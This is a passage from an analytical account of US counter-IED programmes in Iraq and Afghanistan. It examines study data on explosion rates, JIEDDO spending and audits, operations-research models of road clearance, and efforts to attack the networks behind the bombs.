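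Trebbi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a later version of the study, published in a journal in 2020. The online *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* has the same 36,690 explosions behind the casualty analysis (nine more than the headline count) and the same main estimates where the two versions overlap. The largest change is in a check that groups events by district and week, which now covers 28,162 district-weeks instead of 24,603. Explosion rates in that check were flat or rising, depending on the model. The flat result deserves more weight because the model that found a rise adjusts separately for the year and the week of the year, which together fix the date and leave no independent trend to estimate.

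### Explanations for a level rate

Trebbi and colleagues believe the new equipment worked until insurgents adapted, so that gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They infer this indirectly, because they could not check whether explosions fell when a new detector arrived in a district and rose again later. They spent more than two years trying to get the necessary records of countermeasures declassified, but the data were too sensitive.

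It is unlikely that the equipment was generally ineffective from the start and the money wasted. The early jammers clearly worked for a time, and insurgents redesigned their bombs, which they would not have bothered to do if the old ones still worked. But a few successful devices don't show that the whole programme was worthwhile.

Equipment may also deserve less of the credit than training. In War on the Rocks' *Ghosts of the Road* (2025), two US Navy officers, Andrew Tenbusch and Trevor Phillips-Levine, suggest that training perhaps did the most to reduce casualties, though they give no figures. Oates also thought that training soldiers about the bombs and the networks behind them probably gave the best return per dollar.

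In the 2017 version of their study, Trebbi and colleagues model how a poor insurgency might keep pace with a rich government. Over two periods, insurgents spend a fixed budget on attacking capability, A, and the government spends its own on defensive capability, D. An attack succeeds with probability A/(A + D). Each side also learns from what the other has already deployed, so a new jammer protects convoys now, but bomb makers can study it for the next period.

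In this model, the insurgents' success rate stays constant only if the ratio of the government's learning rate to the insurgents' equals the square of the same ratio for their budgets. A government with ten times the money would have to learn a hundred times as fast. The model also implies that the insurgents' chance of success in the final period equals their share of the two sides' combined budgets. If budgets mean money, that is far from what happened. At Shell's price of $265 each, 80,101 bombs would cost about $21 million, while Trebbi and colleagues put American spending at $80 billion or more. Even if the insurgents' true costs were a hundred times higher, the model would predict a success rate below 3%, but 46% of the planted bombs exploded. The model illustrates how learning could offset spending, but it does not explain the Afghan numbers.

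Errors in the records could also hide a real trend. Trebbi and colleagues expected troops to get better at reporting explosions over time. This would make the found-and-cleared rate appear to fall, so a rate that looks level could conceal a modest improvement. In the journal appendix, they also consider whether Afghan commanders hid casualties to make their districts look ready for handover. If so, Afghan casualty rates rose more steeply than the records show. They doubt that many coalition casualties are missing, because coalition reports went through several rounds of checking. Record-keeping got worse at the very end of 2014, so they left those weeks out.

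Because they analysed only the proportion of bombs that exploded, not the total number, they are less concerned that Afghan forces may have reported fewer attacks in later years. This reasoning works only if the unreported bombs resemble the reported ones. If police reported the explosions that killed people but not the bombs they dug up, the recorded share of finds would be too low.

Troops may also have used better protection to take on harder tasks. A unit with radar and heavy armour can use roads it would previously have avoided, and it will encounter more dangerous bombs there. Its found-and-cleared rate could stay at 50% while the number of usable roads increased. Comparing bombs within the same map square partly corrects for this, but the squares are large enough to contain both a paved highway and a farm track.

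### What the spending prevented

A level rate does not show how many casualties the countermeasures prevented, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without them. It might have become much worse, since insurgents were improving their bombs throughout. For this reason, Trebbi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the investments in countermeasures were "not necessarily wasteful."

The 2018 version makes a rough estimate, using the Afghan police as a stand-in for a force without new countermeasures. The police changed their equipment little during the war, and explosions against them became more likely to cause casualties. If the coalition's casualty rate had worsened at the same pace, 849 more attacks would have killed or wounded coalition troops.

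To compare that benefit with the cost, Trebbi and colleagues valued a soldier's life at about $10 million, the kind of figure economists use to judge safety spending, and assumed 1 to 1.5 casualties per attack. The benefit comes to roughly $8.5 billion to $12.7 billion. Spending was at least $80 billion, so the return was 10% to 15%, and each prevented attack cost about $94 million. They describe these figures as conjectures.

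Some of the analysis's assumptions make the spending look better than it was. The analysis prices every casualty as a death, although many of these soldiers would have been wounded and survived. The police may also have suffered more because they took over dangerous duties as coalition troops withdrew, in which case the coalition's rate would not have worsened as much.

Other assumptions make the spending look worse, and these probably matter more. The $80 billion is roughly the sum of eight years of JIEDDO's budget, at about $4 billion a year, and the $50 billion for mine-resistant vehicles. Both also supplied Iraq, but the estimate counts only lives in Afghanistan. It also leaves out the explosions that troops prevented by finding the bomb, and puts no value on being able to use the roads.

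The choice of comparison makes an even larger difference. The figure of 849 attacks reflects only a worsening trend that the coalition avoided, and leaves out how much safer its troops already were than Afghans in pickup trucks. Roughly 15,500 of the recorded explosions hit coalition forces. If 75% of those had caused casualties, as for unsupported Afghan army units, instead of 30%, there would have been about 7,000 more attacks with casualties. At $10 million each, preventing them would be worth about $70 billion, nearly the whole cost. This estimate is too high because it credits the programme with armour that the coalition had before 2006, but it shows that the true return could be several times higher than 15%.

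### More bombs at the same rate

Even if the found-and-cleared rate stays constant, explosions increase as the number of bombs grows. Pellerin reports 2,677 IED incidents in Afghanistan in 2007 and 8,994 in 2009. The 2010 total of 14,661 bombs was more than 60% higher than the 2009 figure. If troops found half of the bombs each year, explosions rose from about 1,300 in 2007 to 7,300 in 2010. To keep explosions at the 2007 level, troops would have had to find 91% of the bombs planted in 2010.

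In Iraq, by contrast, IED incidents fell from nearly 24,000 in 2007 to just over 1,100 in the first nine and a half months of 2010. Oates gave a detection rate of about 50% for both countries. Changes in the number of bombs insurgents planted therefore affected the number of explosions far more than changes in the share that troops found. Violence of all kinds fell in Iraq from mid-2007, so the drop in incidents is not evidence that clearance had improved.

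The growth in Afghanistan helps explain why the same officials could sound both satisfied and alarmed. Oates said in October 2010 that "we're making progress". Defence IQ reports that after he retired, he admitted the effort was not working effectively in Helmand and Kandahar, the southern provinces where insurgents planted the most IEDs. Common Dreams calculates that IEDs accounted for 59% of the 14,627 Americans killed or wounded in Afghanistan from 2009 to 2011.

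Coalition casualties later fell, mainly because Afghan forces replaced coalition troops on the roads. As Afghan forces took the lead in 2012, IEDs' share of coalition casualties dropped from 60% to 40%, while IED attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124%. Shell concludes that shifting the risk to the Afghans did more to protect the coalition than new technology did.

Better detection also did little to discourage the bombers. At $265 per bomb, an insurgent cell would spend about $440 on materials for every explosion if patrols found 40% of its bombs, and about $660 if they found 60%. That is a 50% increase, but the extra $220 was trivial to a group that could disable a $525,000 vehicle. It was far too little to make insurgents give up IEDs, which had been JIEDDO's hope.

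Shell writes that bombs got cheaper over the course of the wars while armour, jammers and mine detectors got more expensive. Pellerin gives a figure of nearly $9.5 billion for detecting bombs between fiscal 2006 and 2010. This was probably JIEDDO's entire budget for defeating the device, since adding Pellerin's figures for networks and training brings it almost exactly to JIEDDO's total of about $17 billion. Vehicles cost even more. Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine put the overall cost ratio at 1,000 to 1 in the insurgents' favour, but they don't explain how they calculated it.

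### How JIEDDO measured its work

JIEDDO could not show which of its purchases had kept the rate from falling. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Warfighter Support* (2010) that JIEDDO had no reliable way to measure its overall effectiveness. By then Congress had given JIEDDO more than $17 billion.

JIEDDO mostly measured its own activity, such as how quickly it answered urgent requests from the field and how many of its projects had gone through an operational assessment. Auditors call these outputs, as distinct from outcomes, which in this case would be the effect on the bombing. JIEDDO officials told GAO that they had extreme difficulty measuring outcomes because they couldn't establish a statistical link between their efforts and the trends in IEDs.

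That difficulty came partly from the war itself. Insurgents' tactics, troop numbers and local politics were changing at once, and soldiers in combat had more urgent work than filling in forms about a new detector. But JIEDDO made the problem worse by not requiring designers to build data collection into new devices and by not always studying the devices that failed. For one project, staff could not produce the date, the source or the original concept. GAO also examined 56 of JIEDDO's most expensive projects. JIEDDO had exempted 26 of them from its normal approval process, and for 22 of the other 30 it could not show that it had completed every step.

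Little had changed two years later. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012) identified 17 attempts since 2006 to write or further develop a counter-IED strategy, and found that all of them either fell short of good practice or had been dropped. JIEDDO's plan for 2009 and 2010 contained performance measures, but JIEDDO stopped using them after deciding they were not relevant to its goals. To list its current projects in 2011, JIEDDO's staff had to check 887 funding codes one at a time, and only 223 were active counter-IED projects.

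GAO partly blamed the Pentagon, which had never turned JIEDDO's broad mission into measurable goals. JIEDDO's next plan, in January 2012, had 230 metrics. GAO saw "good potential" in it but had no time to evaluate it before publishing.

According to GAO's follow-up, JIEDDO set up an evaluation division and began working with units in the field to collect data. It declared the weakness resolved in August 2014, three months before the Afghan records end. The evidence of improvement included a larger share of projects with proven results and a shorter average time to deploy them. But deployment time measures JIEDDO's activity and doesn't show how long a device stayed useful once insurgents had seen it.

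## Why is better detection not enough on a road that is mined again?

Even a perfect detector would have missed every bomb that insurgents planted after the last patrol. The number of bombs a convoy met in Iraq or Afghanistan therefore depended on how fast insurgents planted them, how often patrols came, and how good the patrols were at finding them.

### A balance of planting and clearing

*Ratio Game on a Network*, by Washburn, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the simplest published model of a road that is mined again after it is cleared. On each road, insurgents plant x bombs a day, patrols visit y times a day, and each visit has a probability q of removing any given bomb. The average number of bombs on the road is then x/(qy).

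If there are N bombs on the road, patrols remove an average of qyN a day. When that is less than x, the number of new bombs each day, bombs accumulate and patrols remove more because there are more to find. When it is greater than x, the number of bombs falls. The number settles where removals equal arrivals, so qyN = x, which gives the formula N = x/(qy).

Suppose insurgents plant 10 bombs a day, patrols visit once a day on average, and each visit finds half of the bombs. The number of bombs on the road settles at 20, because patrols then remove 10 a day, as many as insurgents plant. The table shows what happens when one quantity changes.

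| Case | Planted per day (x) | Visits per day (y) | Chance of removal per visit (q) | Average bombs on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Better detector | 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 13.3 |
| Perfect detector | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Twice as many patrols | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Half as much planting | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Bombs become harder to find | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 40 |

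The better detector removes a third of the danger, but if insurgents respond with bombs that cut q to 0.25, the road becomes twice as dangerous as it was at the start. Halving the planting rate has the same effect as doubling qy, so the choice between them depends on which is cheaper. A patrol that already finds half of the bombs can at most double its detection rate, while planting could fall by any factor.

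Each extra patrol helps less than the one before. On the invented road, a second daily patrol takes 10 bombs off the road, a third takes off another 3.3, and a fourth another 1.7.

The model also shows why a count of bombs found is a poor measure of a patrol's skill. Once the number of bombs on the road levels off, patrols remove 10 a day in every row of the table except the one where planting halves. A better detector raises the count only until fewer bombs are left to find. After that, the count measures how many bombs insurgents are planting.

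### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding a given bomb. But if one patrol misses a bomb because it contains little metal, the next patrol will probably miss it too. Suppose that half of the 10 bombs planted each day are easy to find, with a 90% chance per visit, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance of finding a newly planted bomb is still 50%, but the number of bombs on the road settles at about 56 instead of 20, and 50 of them are the hard kind. A few designs that the detector usually misses can therefore affect how many bombs remain more than its average detection rate does.

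Bombs also leave the road by exploding. *Allocation of clearance assets in IED warfare* (Washburn and Ewing, 2011) counts each encounter between a convoy and a bomb as removing the bomb. The simpler model ignores this, and Washburn defends the omission on the condition that ordinary traffic removes far fewer bombs than deliberate clearance does. The Afghan records don't fit that condition, since 46% of the recorded planted bombs exploded.

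Halving the number of bombs planted prevents more explosions than doubling the effectiveness of patrols, once we count the bombs that explosions remove. Suppose insurgents plant 10 bombs a day, of which patrols clear 5 and the other 5 explode. If patrols become twice as effective and traffic stays the same, they clear two bombs for every one that explodes, and explosions fall to 3.3 a day. If insurgents plant half as many bombs instead, explosions fall to 2.5 a day. Better patrols help less because some of the bombs they would have found explode before they arrive.

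Washburn also considers the objection that the people in a convoy care whether any bomb hits it, which the average number of bombs on the road doesn't settle. He replies that the average is a good guide when each bomb has only a small chance of hitting the convoy. With 20 bombs that each have a 1% chance, the risk of at least one hit is about 18%, and removing half of the bombs almost halves it. If each bomb has a 10% chance, the risk is 88%, and removing half of them lowers it only to 65%. On a very dangerous road, a large improvement in clearance may still leave a convoy likely to be hit.

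The planting rate may not stay fixed either. Insurgents who want a certain number of successful attacks can plant more bombs when patrols find more, so an increase in q could increase x. They can also plant decoys, which cost less than bombs and take up patrols' time, so patrols cover less road and y falls.

### The value of a secret clearance plan

Washburn's paper then treats a whole road network as a game. The insurgents choose how to divide their bombs among the roads. The other side chooses how to divide its patrols and which route a convoy will take, trying to minimise the number of bombs the convoy meets.

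In the simplest case, two identical roads connect the same two places. If the insurgents don't know which one the convoy will use, they have to split their bombs between the two roads. The planner can pick a road at random and send every patrol there. The convoy then meets half as many bombs as it would if the insurgents knew the choice and planted them all on that road.

In Washburn's larger example, five roads form four possible routes, and bombs are much easier to find on some roads than on others. The convoy meets about 12.6 bombs on average if the clearance plan stays secret and 21 if the insurgents can see it. These figures assume that insurgents plant as many bombs a day across the network as there are clearance visits. Twice as many visits would halve both figures. Secrecy cuts the number of bombs the convoy meets by 40%, and without it the military would need two-thirds more clearance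 visits for the same result.

To get down to 12.6, the planner picks one of three routes at random, with probabilities of 47%, 33% and 20%, and never uses the fourth. Patrols then clear only the roads on the chosen route, and most visits go where bombs are hardest to find. On the most likely route, for example, 79% of visits go to whichever of its two roads makes bombs harder to find.

Insurgents can push the number back up to 21 without learning the convoy's route, by watching the patrols and dividing their bombs among the roads in the same proportions. Their best strategy is a fixed division of bombs that works just as well when the other side knows it.

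Washburn regards this as the most serious problem with applying his game to a real war, because insurgents can usually see where patrols go. Stars and Stripes' *Troops combat Taliban's new weapon of choice* reports that clearance teams drove 15-ton vehicles that were "hard to miss" and that insurgents studied their procedures. Army captains Weakley and Ng, in *Redefining Route Clearance for Future Operations* (2014), add that local people can report a patrol by phone long before it reaches its destination. They were answering the argument that patrols were predictable only because units were careless about security.

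Washburn therefore treats 12.6 as the best that secrecy could achieve and 21 as what to expect without it. Even 12.6 may be optimistic, because the formula gives the number of bombs a road settles at after patrols have kept to the same plan for some time, and insurgents could notice the plan in that time.

### Bombs planted between the sweep and the convoy

One way around this is to clear the road at what Washburn calls "the last minute", before insurgents can react. His formula doesn't cover that case, because it assumes patrols arrive at random times and at a steady average rate. With one patrol and one convoy, a planner instead has to count the bombs that the patrol misses and any that insurgents plant between the patrol and the convoy.

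In another invented example, a road has 8 bombs in it, and insurgents plant one more every hour after the patrol passes. A patrol with a good detector finds 75% of the bombs, and the convoy follows six hours later. The convoy meets the 2 bombs the patrol missed and 6 new ones, for a total of 8, as many as there were before the sweep. A patrol with a worse detector finds only 50%, but the convoy follows after one hour and meets 4 old bombs and 1 new one, for a total of 5. Even if the detector were perfect, a convoy following six hours later would meet the 6 new bombs.

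Timing matters more when insurgents replant faster. On this road, the better detector finds two more bombs, but insurgents replace those in two hours. If they needed a day to plant each bomb, the six-hour gap would add only a quarter of a bomb on average, and the better detector would be the better choice.

Patrols are so slow that the gap between patrol and convoy is hard to keep short along the whole road. At 6 kilometres an hour, the usual pace in one part of Afghanistan, a patrol needs five hours to sweep 30 kilometres, while a convoy driving at 30 kilometres an hour needs one. To catch up with the patrol at the far end, the convoy has to leave four hours later. Insurgents then have four hours to plant new bombs on the first stretch of road, but almost no time on the last.

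If the patrol instead starts at the far end and sweeps towards the convoy, the convoy can leave as soon as the patrol arrives. The first stretch has then just been swept, but the convoy reaches the far end six hours after the patrol swept it. The best schedule therefore depends on which stretches insurgents favour and how quickly they come back. The convoy could also crawl behind the patrol, which removes the delay but keeps the convoy on a dangerous road for five hours instead of one.

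Planners didn't always have the information they needed to time sweeps well. *Optimization-based routing and scheduling of IED-detection assets in contemporary military operations* (Marks, 2009) presents a computer method for scheduling clearance teams. Its experiments confirmed that convoy and patrol schedules helped in planning clearance, and showed how difficult it was to relate the timing of a mission to what planners knew about the risk on the roads. A sweep just before a convoy is clearly better than one a day earlier, but scheduling several sweeps for many convoys requires estimating when insurgents plant bombs, and insurgents can change their habits.

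Some units dealt with the gap by keeping the sweep and the traffic together. In Helmand province in 2013, Marine engineers escorted other units on their missions. In *Safe Travels* (Long, 2013), a platoon sergeant says the job is "to lead any unit on a safe route". CBS News reported late in the war that American crews made the final sweep of any road US forces used, even if Afghan teams had already checked it. CBS described this as a way to protect American troops. The second sweep would have been useful even if the Afghan teams were just as good at finding bombs, because it could catch bombs that insurgents had planted after the first.

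### The dispute over the word "clear"

Weakley and Ng thought that the Army's definition of route clearance obscured the problem of replanted bombs. Units usually took the job to be removing every obstacle along a road so that friendly forces could travel safely, with no particular traffic or time in mind. The captains argued that anyone who had done the work in Iraq or Afghanistan would agree that patrols could eliminate the threat "only for brief stretches of space and time", and a place stayed clear only while friendly troops kept watching it.

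The captains worried most about how a commander in a hurry would understand the word "clear". Staffs colour-coded routes on maps by how clear they were, but units had no shared rule for how quickly a marking went out of date. A commander with years of experience in Iraq might allow for that, but his successor might assume the map was still accurate. The captains wanted concise, shared definitions that tied the risk on a road to the time since its last sweep.

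They also objected that the definition covered too much work, from predicting attacks to collecting forensic evidence. The U.S. Army's *Route Clearance Training for Reserve Component Forces* (2013) gives a similarly broad account, which includes clearing areas away from existing roads, coordinating surveillance, controlling movement and repairing the route.

Weakley and Ng proposed that patrols clear a road only in direct support of a unit about to use it. They quoted a 2010 article from the Army's engineering journal, which argued that any other route clearance patrol (RCP) was "simply putting RCP assets at risk". The article assumed that bombs could destroy clearance vehicles, and that insurgents had more bomb-making material than a brigade had clearance equipment and could predict which roads the coalition would use. If so, a patrol with nobody following it risked a scarce vehicle to remove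 a bomb that insurgents could soon replace.

Critics might say that this would leave civilians exposed on roads that US forces didn't use. The captains replied that it would be better to help the host country build its own clearance teams, because patrols caused long traffic jams, damaged roads and bridges, and frustrated the people they were supposed to protect. They also considered the loss of forensic evidence from bombs on other roads. They said a patrol supporting a convoy could leave some engineers behind to collect evidence, and that troops who went out only to look for it might attract more bombs.

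Some engineers instead increased their patrols. Stars and Stripes' *Defying convention, GIs go where IEDs are* describes a route clearance company whose predecessors had reduced traffic on a heavily bombed route, which lowered the number of explosions and injuries. The new commander, Captain Brian Sayer, wanted to secure the road "once and for all", so his soldiers patrolled it heavily. This exposed them to attacks, but they believed it let them go on the offensive against the bombers.

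Weakley and Ng accepted that troops could keep a road clear by watching it, and Sayer's company was trying to stay long enough to do so. The two sides disagreed about whether it was worth the soldiers and vehicles. A company can saturate one road but not every road in a province, and insurgents can move to another.

The x/(qy) formula helps identify the main question, which is how the planting rate responds to patrols. If insurgents kept planting at the same rate, sweeping a road once a week instead of once a day would eventually leave seven times as many bombs in it, and the convoy's own patrol would face them all. Weakley and Ng expected insurgents to plant mainly where they could reliably hit US forces. If they were right, fewer patrols would attract fewer bombs. Sayer's approach depended on a constant presence making planting too dangerous. All of these effects are plausible, and the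 largest probably varied from road to road.

### A $265 bomb against a $525,000 vehicle

Cost is another reason to doubt that better detection alone could be enough. Shell's figures are $265 for a bomb and $525,000 for a vehicle. If insurgents had to plant 20 bombs to disable one vehicle, they would still spend only $5,300, about 1% of the vehicle's cost. The two costs would be equal only if better detection and armour forced insurgents to plant nearly 2,000 bombs for each vehicle they disabled.

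That is good evidence that the military couldn't make IEDs unaffordable, but it doesn't show that the vehicles were a waste of money. The ratio leaves out the value of the crew's lives. At the $10 million per life that Trebbi and colleagues used, $525,000 vehicles pay for themselves if they prevent one death for every 19 vehicles lost. Shell himself says that the new equipment saved lives and gave troops more freedom to move. A disabled vehicle may also be repairable, in which case the loss is less than its full price.

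The $265 also leaves out the people the insurgents needed to make and plant the bombs, some of whom were killed or captured. And a rich country can afford an exchange that would ruin a poor one.

Cost comparisons for the whole war often overstate the gap between the two sides. A 2016 article from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, criticizes American spending of billions against a weapon priced at "only a few dollars". This compares the price of an entire programme with that of a single bomb. A fair comparison has to count all of the insurgents' bombs, although the gap in total spending was still enormous.

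A commander with a limited budget needs to compare the different ways of reducing explosions. On the invented road with 20 bombs, adding a second daily patrol or halving the planting rate would cut the number to 10. If the patrol cost less, it would be the better buy, however cheap the bombs were. But it would have to go out every day, and the number of bombs would start to climb again as soon as it stopped. Acting against the bombers could cost less in the long run if planting stayed low afterwards, but more if their cells soon replaced them.

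## What did the military do to "attack the network"?

The military tried to capture or kill the people behind IEDs before they could plant more. Recovered bombs were among its best leads, because they often carried traces of their makers. Atkinson reports that Army officers talked as early as 2003 of moving the effort "left of boom", meaning before an explosion. But the House Armed Services Committee described the first attempts against networks as "erratic and slow to develop".

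### Who was in a network

*Attacking IED networks* (Millham, 2011) describes the roles within IED networks in Afghanistan. Financiers paid for materials, often with money from drugs or other crime. Smugglers brought the materials over the border, planners chose the targets, and builders assembled the bombs. Low-level insurgents and hired helpers did the dangerous work of planting and triggering them, often for small sums or because more senior insurgents forced them to.

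Planters were the easiest members of a cell to replace. Burnett, the engineer who had hunted IEDs in Iraq and later became JIEDDO's senior enlisted adviser, calls planters "a dime a dozen" in AFCEA's *Neutralizing the Network to Defeat IEDs*. He wanted to trace each bomb back to where it was assembled and who paid for it. Lookouts were probably just as easy to replace, since the job takes little skill. Builders need training and financiers need money and contacts, so a cell would usually take longer to replace them.

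American forces recorded 3,229 IEDs in Iraq in March 2007, or about 20 for each of the 160 known cells. If a cell had one builder and several planters, arresting a planter might prevent a bomb or two, while arresting the builder could stop all 20 until the cell found a new builder. But a builder of simple pressure-plate bombs was probably easier to replace than a supplier of explosively formed penetrators.

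Some cells had no chain of command to trace. JIEDDO's deputy director, Keesee, says in AFCEA's *Improvised Explosive Devices A Multifaceted Threat* that some Iraqi groups were hierarchical, some had foreign connections, and others were little more than street gangs. Many smugglers in Afghanistan belonged to larger criminal syndicates. JIEDDO's analysts admitted to the House committee that the networks they studied rarely dealt only in IEDs, since the people who moved bomb parts also moved other contraband.

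### From a bomb to a raid

The cycle often began when a clearance patrol found a bomb. The patrol could call in a Combined Explosives Exploitation Cell, a team of explosives, intelligence and police specialists. The team looked for fingerprints, signs of a particular bomb maker and anything unusual about how the bomb had been used. An exploded bomb could still provide evidence, though an intact one usually provided more. Blowing up a bomb where it lay was often safest for the patrol, but it destroyed much of the evidence.

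Laboratories then compared the parts with those from other incidents. JIEDDO says analysts looked for patterns in where bombs turned up and how they were made, and built profiles of individual makers. Similar workmanship in two bombs suggests the same person built both, but it could also mean two builders had the same teacher. A matching fingerprint is much stronger evidence of a link.

A fingerprint identifies someone only if the database already contains that person's prints, so troops collected biometric information (body measurements such as fingerprints) from Iraqi residents, hoping to tell peaceful civilians from insurgents, according to Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007). Unmatched prints were still worth keeping because they could link several bombs to one unknown person, whom soldiers might identify if they took his prints at a checkpoint a year later.

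A fingerprint on a bomb part proves only that someone touched it, and that person might be the shopkeeper who sold it. Analysts therefore had to combine prints with other evidence, which the military calls intelligence fusion. JIEDDO's Counter-IED Operations Integration Center did this work, and General Metz told the House Armed Services Committee in 2009 that it drew on more than 100 databases. Brigades and smaller units sent it 696 requests in fiscal 2008, up from 137 the year before, so the service was reaching the troops who carried out raids.

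Much of the other evidence came from local people. The U.S. Army's *Organization Makes Progress Defeating IEDs* reports that tips from Iraqis rose from 4,250 in September 2006 to 10,070 in January 2007. General Montgomery Meigs, then JIEDDO's director, said that if the trend were a stock, "you'd want to be in it". The figures don't show how many tips were true. Some informants wanted to stop the bombing, but others may have wanted a reward or revenge on a neighbour.

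The House committee shows how these methods could work together in its invented case of the bomb maker's fingerprint. Once analysts have the suspect's name and village, a drone films his home around the clock for several days and records vehicles unloading suspicious packages. The footage and the fingerprint are enough to justify an arrest. Soldiers plan a raid with the fusion centre's help, capture him without casualties and collect evidence for his trial. Every step in the story succeeds, and a forensic team arrives within 20 minutes of the explosion. Metz told the committee that the centre had supported 213 real missions in 18 months. Troops killed or captured 691 people in those missions.

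Soldiers could use what they seized in one raid to find targets for the next. In March 2008, the head of US Central Command wanted every combat battalion to have a squad trained in searching, and JIEDDO built mock Iraqi houses where these squads could practise. Analysts who went through captured documents and equipment found the names of suicide bombers. They also found ways of triggering bombs that the military had not known about, and JIEDDO described these to troops in the field.

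Clearance and raids therefore depended on each other. Patrols supplied bomb parts to the analysts, and the analysts told patrols what to look for and where. The fusion centre supported clearance missions directly and advised convoys on how to move safely. Jamming gave the analysts much less evidence, because a patrol that jams a bomb without noticing it leaves the bomb in the ground.

### Task Force 714

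A special operations task force outside JIEDDO ran the most aggressive campaign against insurgent networks in Iraq. Shultz (2018) writes in *The Irreducible Minimum* that the force, which he calls TF-714, had trained for hostage rescues and occasional precise raids, and spent 2003 hunting Saddam Hussein's former officials. It then faced al-Qaeda in Iraq, a much larger organisation with its own bomb workshops, financiers, arms buyers and media centres.

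TF-714 carried out 18 raids in August 2004. General Stanley McChrystal, its commander, thought they were excellent but "couldn't make a dent" in the insurgency. Two years later, the force carried out 300 raids in a month.

To reach that pace, the task force had to find targets and make decisions much faster. McChrystal brought people from the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies into a joint organisation with the raiding units, and let more junior officers make decisions without waiting for senior commanders. The task force followed a cycle called "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze, disseminate", which meant identifying a person, locating him, capturing or killing him, searching what he had with him, working out what it meant and sharing the results. Speed mattered because a captured man's associates would soon change their phones and move house.

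TF-714 concentrated on middle managers, such as those who ran bomb workshops or handled money. They had to travel and communicate to do their jobs, which made them easier to find. McChrystal thought trying to pick out the one essential person in a network was "a fool's mission". He aimed to remove managers faster than al-Qaeda could replace them, and leave it with younger, less experienced ones.

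The pace of the raids mattered. Suppose a manager lasts four months on average before a raid removes him, and his group needs one month to replace him. The job is then vacant a fifth of the time. If raids come twice as often, managers last only two months, the job is vacant a third of the time, and the average manager has half as much experience. As on a mined road, the effect depends on how fast removal is compared with replacement, and it lasts only while the raids continue.

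Admiral William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and later his successor, says the force could measure some of this. It could see a bomb-making unit's output fall, time the unit's recovery and then raid it again. But McChrystal admitted that nobody knew how many managers there were, so the force could count the ones it removed but didn't know what share of the total they were. Shultz also relies heavily on interviews with the task force's commanders, and his figures for the pace of raids are inconsistent. He writes that the task force kept up 300 raids a month from 2006 to 2009, but quotes a commander who put the 2009 rate at two or three a night, which is at most about 90 a month.

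### Electronics and fertiliser

Another way to attack a network was to cut off its materials. Millham compares this to the Allied bombing of German ball-bearing factories and oil fields in the Second World War. Germany had stocks of ball bearings and dispersed its factories, and the official American survey after the war found that the raids on the ball-bearing industry had no measurable effect on essential war production. The attacks on oil did far more damage.

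JIEDDO reported one clear success against a supplier in Iraq. In 2008, a multinational investigation traced electronic bomb components to the Sea Sun Company, a front for al-Qaeda in Iraq, and authorities detained several of its members. Coalition forces then saw far fewer bombs with those components. The company was a good target because it was a major source and its members worked for the insurgents. But insurgents could still use other triggers, as they had when jammers blocked their radios, so a shortage of one component did not necessarily mean fewer bombs.

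Fertiliser, the main ingredient of bombs in southern Afghanistan, was much harder to control. Much of it came from Pakistan, where factories made it legally for farmers. The Afghan government banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in early 2010, but the ban could not stop production across the border. American officials pressed the main Pakistani producer to monitor its distributors more closely. But bomb makers needed only a small fraction of the factories' output, so smugglers could lose many shipments and still deliver enough.

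Troops intercepted some of the material. JIEDDO bought portable devices that could identify suspicious powders and liquids, and Burnett named detecting small amounts of homemade explosive or its ingredients as one of JIEDDO's two big technical challenges. Even a perfect detector would not have solved the problem, because fertiliser on an Afghan farm is usually there for farming. And when fertiliser became harder to get, some bomb-makers switched to another industrial chemical.

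The restrictions may still have had some effect even though builders switched ingredients, since new ingredients may cost more and builders have to learn to use them. But whether the restrictions reduced the number of bombs depends on how much the switch slowed builders down, which a count of seized fertiliser doesn't measure.

### What the money bought

According to Pellerin, JIEDDO spent $5.4 billion from fiscal 2006 to 2010 on attacking the networks of people behind the bombs, compared with nearly $9.5 billion on defeating the bombs themselves and $2 billion on training.

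JIEDDO shifted its spending toward attacking networks over time. Keesee told AFCEA that when JIEDDO began, almost 80% of its money went into preventing explosions or limiting their effects, and that about two years later the share was down to half. Of the money JIEDDO committed, 32% went to attacking networks in fiscal 2007 and 38% in fiscal 2008. JIEDDO attributed the change to its earlier success against devices, which had freed money for other work.

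Forensic work made up about 3% of what JIEDDO committed to attacking networks in fiscal 2008, when it gave $46.2 million to the agencies that analysed bombs and profiled their makers. The network budget also paid for much more expensive things, such as surveillance sensors and signal-interception equipment. In October 2010, Oates was planning to send about 800 analysts to the war zone over the following year.

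These totals leave out most of the cost of armoured vehicles and surveillance aircraft, as well as the pay of the soldiers who carried out raids. The ratio of $5.4 billion to $9.5 billion therefore reflects JIEDDO's priorities better than those of the military as a whole.

Some of the network money probably paid for duplicate work. A March 2008 study by US Strategic Command counted 185 separate efforts to attack human networks across the Defense Department, with no central coordination, which it called "ad-hocracy". GAO found general agreement that JIEDDO's fusion centre was valuable to troops, but worried about its poor coordination with other intelligence organisations. Marine intelligence officials told the House committee that the centre's products were useful, though the Marines had long run similar centres.

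### The submarine comparison

Meigs had written *Slide Rules and Submarines*, a book about how American scientists helped defeat German submarines in the Second World War. Popular Science's *What Submarine Warfare and Cyber Security Can Teach Us About Defeating IEDs* credits him with seeing the resemblance to IEDs, though it mistakenly describes the submarines as the targets. Sadowski's *Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) draws on Meigs's book to make the comparison in more detail.

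In both wars, attackers hid along routes their targets had to use, and the American military was badly prepared. German submarines sank an average of 87 ships a month in the nine months after Pearl Harbor. Civilian scientists calculated that an attack on a submerged submarine had a one-in-twenty chance of success. When they asked the Navy for figures to check this against, they learned that it did not know how well its equipment worked when an average crew used it in wartime.

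A new group of scientists collected and analysed records of attacks on submarines, and some of them went to sea with the crews. They used the results to improve how ships and aircraft searched and attacked. Sadowski writes that their work eventually led to tactics that made Allied attacks ten times as lethal.

He compares JIEDDO's police advisers, who accompanied units in Iraq and Afghanistan, to the scientists on the ships. He also compares the fusion centre's support for raids to the Allied campaign against the submarines that refuelled others at sea. This second parallel is the best argument for attacking the network. A refuelling submarine, like a bomb builder or financier, kept many attackers in action, so losing it hurt the enemy more than losing any one attacker.

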